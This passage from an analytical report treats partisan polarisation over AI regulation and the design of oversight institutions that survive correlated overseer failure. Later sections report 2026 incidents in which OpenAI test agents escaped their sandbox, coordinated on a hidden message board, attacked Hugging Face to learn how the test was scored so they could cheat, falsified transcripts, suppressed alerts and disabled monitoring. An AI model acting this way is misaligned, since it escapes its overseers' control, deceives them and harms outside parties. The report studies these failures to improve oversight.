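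There is less evidence on how views of AI differ by party outside the United States. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, and 37% trusted the United States. In many of these countries, people on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did. These results are about whom people trust to regulate AI, so they don't show that left and right disagree about whether it is dangerous.

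### How party cues change opinions

A party cue is information about which side supports a proposal. In experiments published in 2003, Geoffrey Cohen found that liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy if they believed Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they believed Republicans did. The students thought they had judged the policy on its content.

Partisan cues can also affect whether people want a human in charge at all. *Ad Machina* describes a 2024 experiment in which about 2,500 Americans said whether AI should set the country's base interest rate. Donald Trump had appointed Jerome Powell, who then chaired the central bank, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully mention either president. People were more supportive of handing the decision to AI when they read that a president from the other party had appointed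 Powell. Some people may therefore accept weaker human oversight of AI if they associate the human with the other party.

A cue can also discredit a source of facts. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Participants who received the warning pushed back more and were less receptive. A politician who dislikes an audit could presumably discredit the auditor in the same way, although the warning left most of the chatbot's persuasive effect intact.

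Arguments can still persuade voters whose party leader takes the opposite position. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes with the opposing position of their own party's leader. The leader's position changed opinions, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people saw that position. Most of these experiments measured answers given immediately after a single message. Years of repeated party cues could have a larger effect, as the history of climate policy suggests.

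### Climate change and air safety

In the late 1990s, Gallup found that nearly half of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two in five Republicans. The evidence for warming had grown stronger, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had turned a general concern into proposed limits that would cost particular industries money, and politicians, companies and campaigners increasingly took sides.

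Air safety has remained a concern of both parties in the United States. In 2024 the Senate passed a large aviation law by 88 votes to 4 and the House by 387 to 26. The parties argued over details such as pilots' retirement age, but neither made opposition to safety rules part of its identity. Crashes are hard to deny, voters of both parties fly, and airlines lose customers if people are afraid to fly. Two examples can't show which of these reasons matters most.

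Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, suggest how AI could become a partisan issue, as climate policy did. They surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied debates over AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can turn an issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who speaks for the proposal, and which existing policy field the issue becomes part of. Early AI bills often had support from both parties because academics spoke for them, the rules were flexible, and sponsors kept them separate from fields the parties were already fighting over. Agreement became harder as proposals grew stricter and lobbying became better organised. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited answered the survey, so their case studies of the debates are probably better evidence.

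Data centres may be drawing AI into one of those older fights. In an August 2026 survey, majorities of both parties (76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans) opposed building them in their communities, mostly because of the environment, quality of life and utility bills. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that opponents were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers took party and ideology into account. If voters come to see AI safety as part of environmental politics, Republicans who want human control over AI could find it harder to say so.

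### The dispute over state AI laws

The main American dispute over AI in 2026 was about whether the states or the federal government should write the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

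In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which the Illinois, California and New York laws cover. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed changing the clause so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed by the end of November.

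Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company can't easily follow 50 sets of definitions and deadlines. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it. He also warned that small companies would suffer most and might leave some states (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

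Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a comprehensive law and that states can test different approaches. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed an earlier proposal to suspend state laws for three years because, he told the same panel, "three years is a lifetime in AI."

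Fiefia's own bill shows that the dispute doesn't follow party lines. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it passed a House committee in Utah without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the Republican White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result doesn't show that he won because of the bill.

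Another argument against restraint is that it protects the leading companies. A $2 million audit takes 20% of the revenue of a company earning $10 million, but only 0.4% of the revenue of one earning $500 million. Privacy law provides evidence for this concern. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Exempting small developers helps, and the FRONTIER Act does this by covering only developers that use more than a very large amount of computing to train a model. But an exemption doesn't address the same objection to a pause, because a ban on training bigger models would leave today's leaders with the best ones.

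Others argue that restraint would give China more power. A US rule may not bind a Chinese developer, and if that developer took the lead, Americans might come to rely on systems they have even less power to correct. The strength of this argument depends on the correction. Reporting an incident within 15 days takes little time away from research, while halting all training for a year could lose the United States its lead. A majority of voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might fall behind (Swartz, 2026, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*), though the survey does not show whether the rules would have that effect.

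The compromise of letting stricter state laws survive also leaves a gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. For example, a state might require a report within 72 hours but only for injuries, while the federal law allows 15 days but covers every break-in by an AI agent. Each law is stricter in one respect, and a company could spend years in court arguing about which applies.

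Even when the public agrees, most bills need votes from both parties to become law. Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republican senators. If the president vetoes a bill, they need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

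### AI that widens or narrows the division

AI can make these divisions worse. Earlier evidence showed that it can out-argue skilled people and make agreement easy to fake, and a campaign could use both abilities to attack or defend a regulator. AI can also help people agree on facts. In experiments published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot answered their reasons with evidence over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

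Esther Boissin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and found similar reductions whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. Follow-up work by Costello's group suggests that the effect comes mainly from evidence, since it largely disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without any. But the same group reported in 2026 that a chatbot instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief about as much as one arguing against it lowered belief. The method therefore helps with disputes about facts only if people have good reason to trust whoever instructs the chatbot.

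What people see on social media can also raise or lower their hostility to the other party. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used an AI model to find posts hostile to the other party in the feeds of 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, some users saw fewer of these posts and others saw more. In that short time, the first group's feelings towards the other party became slightly warmer and the second group's slightly colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

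In the most relevant experiment on policy disagreements, published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. An AI model drafted a statement that the whole group might support, members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements took account of the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view.

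The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that AI does better than a professional mediator. The team repeated the finding in an online assembly representative of the UK population, but the groups were not bargaining over a real law. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was wrong. In a dispute about AI, having an AI company's product write the compromise is a further problem. An assembly could use such a tool for a first draft if members can see every change and a person edits the final text.

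### Assemblies, investigators and agreed triggers

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Ireland's 99-member assembly on abortion met for five weekends and recommended legalising it. In 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But in 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly, though the government had not used the assembly's wording.

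Assemblies have also reduced division in the United States. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters to discuss policy for four days. James Fishkin and colleagues found that, compared with a control group, participants moved closer together on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart and felt warmer towards the other party. But people who did not attend would have had to accept the result without the same experience. An assembly is too slow to make an urgent decision about stopping a dangerous system, but it can help decide in advance which errors justify a stop.

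A trusted investigator helps with disputes about facts. When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds the cause and makes recommendations. It doesn't write the rules or punish anyone, and the law allows no more than three of its five members to come from one party. Both parties have usually respected its findings, but these safeguards have limits, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its Democratic members before the member's term had ended. Climate science has had an international panel since 1988, and the parties still came to disagree more about it. Investigators are therefore most useful for a specific event whose cause they can establish, such as the Medicare breach.

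In November 2026, members of both parties in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members. Politicians can draw attention to an incident, but they face elections and may have backed the system involved, so an independent investigator should establish the facts.

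When two sides agree on a trigger before a crisis, they commit to act before either knows who will benefit. Such agreements can fail, as one did in Germany during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2021 the federal and state governments agreed to restore restrictions wherever weekly cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days, but several states didn't do so when cases passed that level. In April parliament made the rule automatic. This settled who had to act, although researchers still disagree about how much it reduced infections.

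For the benefits system, both parties could agree that new refusals will stop if a review of 400 randomly chosen refusals finds more than 20 wrong. A review would trigger the stop less than once in 10,000 times if 2% of all refusals are wrong, and about 99% of the time if 8% are. Each party could name one of the two people who oversee the sample, and a third person whom both accept could settle doubtful cases. The rule should also state what must happen before refusals can resume, or the parties will fight over that next.

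A legislature can always repeal a trigger. In 2011 the US Congress agreed that automatic spending cuts would take effect if it could not reach a budget deal. It did not reach one, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then softened them several times. A trigger is still useful because politicians have to act in public to undo it, whereas without one they could quietly do nothing. Triggers work less well for AI failures that nobody has thought to measure.

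### Does division protect the public?

Some people would see this conflict as healthy. A society that agrees quickly can agree on something bad, especially if a frightened public or a powerful industry shaped the agreement. Within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, the US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government's mass collection of phone records exceeded what the act allowed. An opposition that wanted to embarrass the government might have questioned the bill more closely in 2001.

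Disagreement can improve decisions even among people with strong views. Feng Shi and colleagues found in 2019 that Wikipedia articles written by politically mixed editors tended to be better than those written by one side. The mixed groups argued more, but Wikipedia's rules gave them a common standard for using sources to settle arguments.

This is a good reason to protect disagreement about policy, but hostility brings much less of that benefit. Opponents improve a correction when they read the audit and find a flaw in it, but not when they reject every audit from the other side. Deadlock also favors whatever is already in place. If the parties can't agree on whether to stop a benefits system, it keeps refusing claims. A company that profits from the delay can capture a divided legislature by persuading just enough members to block a vote.

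The law can make it easier to suspend an AI system briefly than to pass a permanent rule. A regulator might suspend a system for 30 days on its own authority, with the suspension ending unless the legislature voted to extend it. The opposition would have that month to find out whether the danger was real. But the legislature would need to review the suspension properly before extending it. Sixteen parts of the Patriot Act had expiry dates, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

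## Designing institutions that survive the failure of some overseers

A legislature that extends a suspension without looking at the evidence has also failed as an overseer. Training, pay rules and better screens make such failures rarer but don't eliminate them. Designers of oversight arrangements should therefore assume that some overseers will be tired, misled or compromised when an error occurs, and ask whether the others would still correct it.

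### Rules that assume people can oversee

Most rules on human oversight don't address what happens when some overseers fail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

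Green argues that people can't do what these rules assume. An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by having someone approve every decision without reading it. The second kind relies on human judgement, which can make decisions worse. London police thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges' overrides put more people in jail, and the judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. For the third kind, none of the documents defines "meaningful". Several recommend that the system explain its output, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

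He also argues that the rules lend legitimacy to faulty systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it even without his score. But judges have no reason to consult the score if it isn't allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to know whether the score was good enough.

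The same rules make it easy to blame the person closest to the error. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so human review doesn't always fail. But his evidence shows that a legislature shouldn't assume it will succeed, and his proposal reverses the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

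The benefits agency would therefore have to run a seeded-error test before buying the system, while it could still easily refuse the purchase. But the agency would be writing the case for its own project, and a later update could make the evidence outdated. The people who approve the system can also be misled, so the agency still needs overseers who can correct a mistaken approval.

### Institutionalised distrust

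Johann Laux, a legal scholar who builds on Green's work, suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He calls this institutionalised distrust. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and separation of powers are designed for officeholders who might not deserve trust.

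Laux distinguishes two degrees of oversight. First-degree overseers, such as the benefits officer, can change a decision before anyone acts on it, while second-degree overseers, such as auditors or appeals tribunals, can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, the moderators who decide whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, and the Oversight Board, which can restore the post, is a second-degree overseer.

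He derives six principles, which could look like this at the benefits agency:

| Principle | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Justification | The agency shows by testing that its officers catch errors |
| Periodical mandates | A new auditor takes over every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide the most serious cases |
| Limited powers | The body that approves the system does not also hear complaints about it |
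| Accountability | A claimant can challenge a refusal in court |
| Transparency | The agency publishes its test results |

Some of these principles conflict. A new auditor has fewer ties to the supplier but knows less about the system, so Laux recommends combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He developed the principles from democratic theory while the AI Act was still a draft, and they have not been tested together. One of them, collective decisions, is easier to assess because its benefits depend on arithmetic.

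### What a second overseer adds

Suppose two officers check every refusal, and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 4% of the time (20% × 20%). If they tend to miss the same errors, the rate is:

joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each officer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If p is 20% and ρ is 0.5, both officers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of errors. The second officer then stops only 40% of the errors that the first one missed, compared with 80% if their misses were unrelated.

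This is called correlated failure, and hiring more of the same people barely reduces it. The correlation of 0.5 could arise because one error in nine is invisible to everyone in the office, while each officer misses 10% of the rest:

| Officers checking each refusal | Errors all of them miss if misses are unrelated | Errors all of them miss with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
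| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

Suppose that a single officer works with an outside welfare adviser who misses half of all errors, but whose misses are independent of the officer's. Together they miss 10% of errors. Adding a mediocre overseer with a different view of the case catches more errors here than adding any number of good ones who share the officer's blind spot.

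An agency can estimate the correlation between two reviewers' misses by giving both the same 100 seeded errors. If each misses 20 and 12 of those are the same errors, the correlation is 0.5. One of the reviewers can be an automated system. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught fewer of the commands that the classifier had missed than they would have if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's.

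The result also depends on who can block a refusal. Suppose each officer wrongly blocks 10% of correct refusals, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Wrong refusals that go out | Correct refusals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can block | 4% | 19% |
| Two must agree to block | 36% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Requiring two people to agree to stop anything catches fewer errors than letting one person decide alone. Laux points out that two people are usually too few for their individual mistakes to cancel out, and suggests adding a third if the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification is meant to improve competence. Requiring a majority of three avoids most needless blocks, but letting either of two people block is better when a missed error is much worse than a delay.

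The figures in the table were calculated as if people work as carefully in a group as they do alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2004 that guards at nuclear sites may relax when they know others are also on watch. The agency should therefore measure what two officers catch together rather than calculate it from their separate scores.

### Why overseers fail together

Overseers often miss the same thing because they depend on the same supplier, source of information or employer.

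When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, its usual closed AI model refused to analyse the attack because of safety restrictions. The company tried several models before turning to an open one that it could adapt, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by its co-founder Thomas Wolf. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) identifies the open model as GLM 5.2. A closed model from another company would have been a poor backup if it had similar restrictions.

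An agency can look for such shared causes by listing its overseers and what each depends on:

| Overseer | Employer | Main source of information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits officer | The agency | The supplier's case screen | Block one refusal |
| Quality team | The agency | The supplier's case screen | Reopen past refusals |
| Outside auditor | An audit firm assigned by the state | Employers' payroll records | Report to the legislature |
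| Appeals tribunal | The courts | The claimant's documents | Overturn one refusal |
| Advice charity | Donors | Claimants | Publish a pattern |

The state can then cross out one cause at a time to see which overseers fail. If the supplier's screen hides second payslips, or the director forbids overrides, the officer and the quality team both fail. The other three could still discover the problem, but none of them could stop the system, a gap that is easy to miss with five overseers in place. The state could close it by letting the auditor suspend new refusals for a few days.

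### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work offline and mostly alone. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents turned a shared service for installing software into a message board and used the service to reach the internet. Most of the tasks they discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

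METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

On OpenAI's account, several people had a chance to notice:

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What followed |
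|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board or grasp what it meant |
| 5 July | Security staff investigated an outage that the agents had caused | They closed one route and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion | It told the public |
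| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July |

People at OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and some had seen a warning sign by late May, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It took 55 days from the agents' first unintended internet access, on 26 May, to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face. By 19 July the attack had been over for six days, and the agents had since gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

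Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about its role in the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. California's attorney general later filed a complaint citing OpenAI's own claim that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

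On either account, OpenAI's internal failures could not disable Hugging Face's oversight, because Hugging Face had its own staff and logs. It published before OpenAI knew it was involved. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, the agency did not discover the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell it.

### What depended on OpenAI's goodwill

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which was 26 June to 13 July according to METR. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, the dates the investigators mostly focused on.) Because the warning signs in May and OpenAI's own response were out of scope, the investigators could explain what the agents did but not why people had failed to stop them.

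OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR reports that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they found gaps.

The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but even without a fee they faced the same pressure to be lenient as an auditor chosen by the company it audits.

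METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law could give investigators the right to begin one, as air crash investigators have, instead of leaving that decision to the company whose agents caused the incident.

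California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was able to act without an invitation. He subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little beyond public information but admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

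The larger number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). If the figures are right, though, a legal demand that OpenAI only partly answered still revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had.

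### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did correct itself in several ways. After the attack, it isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release.

According to the attorney general's allegations, as reported by IBTimes UK, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. The overseers had gained epistemic access since July, but they still couldn't use it to stop a run quickly.

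Days later, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on training, testing or otherwise using its most capable models with tools. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Shelving a product that could have earned a lot of money is strong evidence that a company can correct itself. But OpenAI chose when each pause began and what it covered, and it would decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Managers under more financial pressure could have chosen differently. The court order California wants would not depend on the company's goodwill in this way.

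### Five conditions for correction

The case suggests what conditions a society needs in order to correct AI systems even when their developer does not, and research on older institutions supports each one.

Institutions need several independent overseers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed 10% of them, the stock market regulator 7% and employees 17%, while journalists and others exposed many of the rest. A country that relied only on auditors and the regulator would have missed most of these cases.

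Overseers must be free to report what they find. In the Hugging Face case, nobody could stop the victim from publishing. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that where more people read newspapers, Indian state governments provided more food and relief in response to poor harvests and floods. States with more readers also differ in other ways, so newspapers may not explain the whole effect.

Dissent also has to be safe for people inside the organisation. In the fraud study, 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given different duties. Nobody has established whether fear played any part at OpenAI in May. An organisation can still reduce the risk by letting any employee send a warning directly to the person who can stop a test, without relying on a manager to recognise its importance.

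Courts and elections must be able to reverse a decision after everyone inside the institution has defended it. Correcting Australia's Robodebt scheme took both. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that individual debts were unlawful, but the government didn't appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method behind them, and the scheme continued for more than two years. A claimant's case in the Federal Court led the government to concede in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people. A public inquiry into who was responsible followed only after voters changed the government in 2022.

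All this takes time, which is the hardest condition to secure with AI. People must notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, while Robodebt's victims waited years for a ruling. Courts can't act as fast as an agent, so something faster has to contain the problem until a court or legislature can decide. For the September escape, that would have meant pausing the run automatically at the first alert and letting people decide afterwards whether to resume.

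The chance to learn from small failures may also run out. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That is one person's opinion, but conditions like these take years to build, so waiting for another warning would be risky.

### Will better AI make human correction unnecessary?

Some people expect human correction to matter less as AI improves, either because systems will reliably do what people intend or because other AI systems will oversee them. The events of 2026 give this view some support. No human team could have read 70,000 messages as the agents sent them. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the automated safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but it had reduced safeguards for these tests. In September, its monitoring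 reacted in minutes, while people took two hours.

However, OpenAI judged the safeguards after the event, and it was assessing its own product. Agents can also interfere with the evidence that an automated overseer relies on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, according to Bonta's account in Scripps News, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

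Correlated failure matters more as overseers improve. Suppose an automated monitor misses only 1% of dangerous actions. If two such monitors have unrelated misses, both will miss about one dangerous action in 10,000. If their misses correlate at 0.5, perhaps because one company trained both on similar data, both will miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as many. The same correlation only tripled the number of cases that both benefits officers missed.

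A perfectly aligned system might need no correction, but people would have to know it was aligned, and much of their evidence would come from the same tests and monitors. They would also have to agree on what the system should do, and monitoring cannot resolve disagreements about that.

So the objection is right about first-degree oversight in many settings. Where AI checks individual actions better than people do, people should hand that task to AI. But they should keep the second-degree work of choosing what the monitors look for, testing them with planted failures, and stopping the system when they disagree with the result. If monitors from several unconnected developers passed such tests for years, people could reasonably check less often. Even then, giving up the power to stop the system would save little and be hard to undo.

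### Who corrects the overseers?

Human overseers can themselves be the problem, because a biased or self-serving intervention would still count as a correction. The judges in Green's survey used their discretion to detain more people, and did so with a racial bias. A minister could switch off a fraud detection system because it had flagged a party donor, or have it changed to investigate her opponents.

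Arranging overseers in a circle, so that each one's decisions can be reversed by another, works better than adding a higher overseer, who would need an overseer too. The director can stop the benefits system, a court can lift the stop, the legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislature. Everyone who intervenes should have to give written reasons, because the next overseer can't review a decision without them.

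If five bodies can each permanently block a system, and each independently blocks 10% of useful systems by mistake, together they will block about 41% of useful systems. It makes more sense to let many people raise an alarm, fewer people impose a short stop, and only a court or legislature make a stop permanent. A minister who stopped a system to protect a donor could then delay it by a few weeks at most, and the auditor and journalists could examine her reasons during that time.

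The circle of overseers stops working if one person can appoint or dismiss all of them, because they will then almost always fail together. Different bodies should therefore appoint them, for terms that end in different years, and nobody should be able to remove an overseer just for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.
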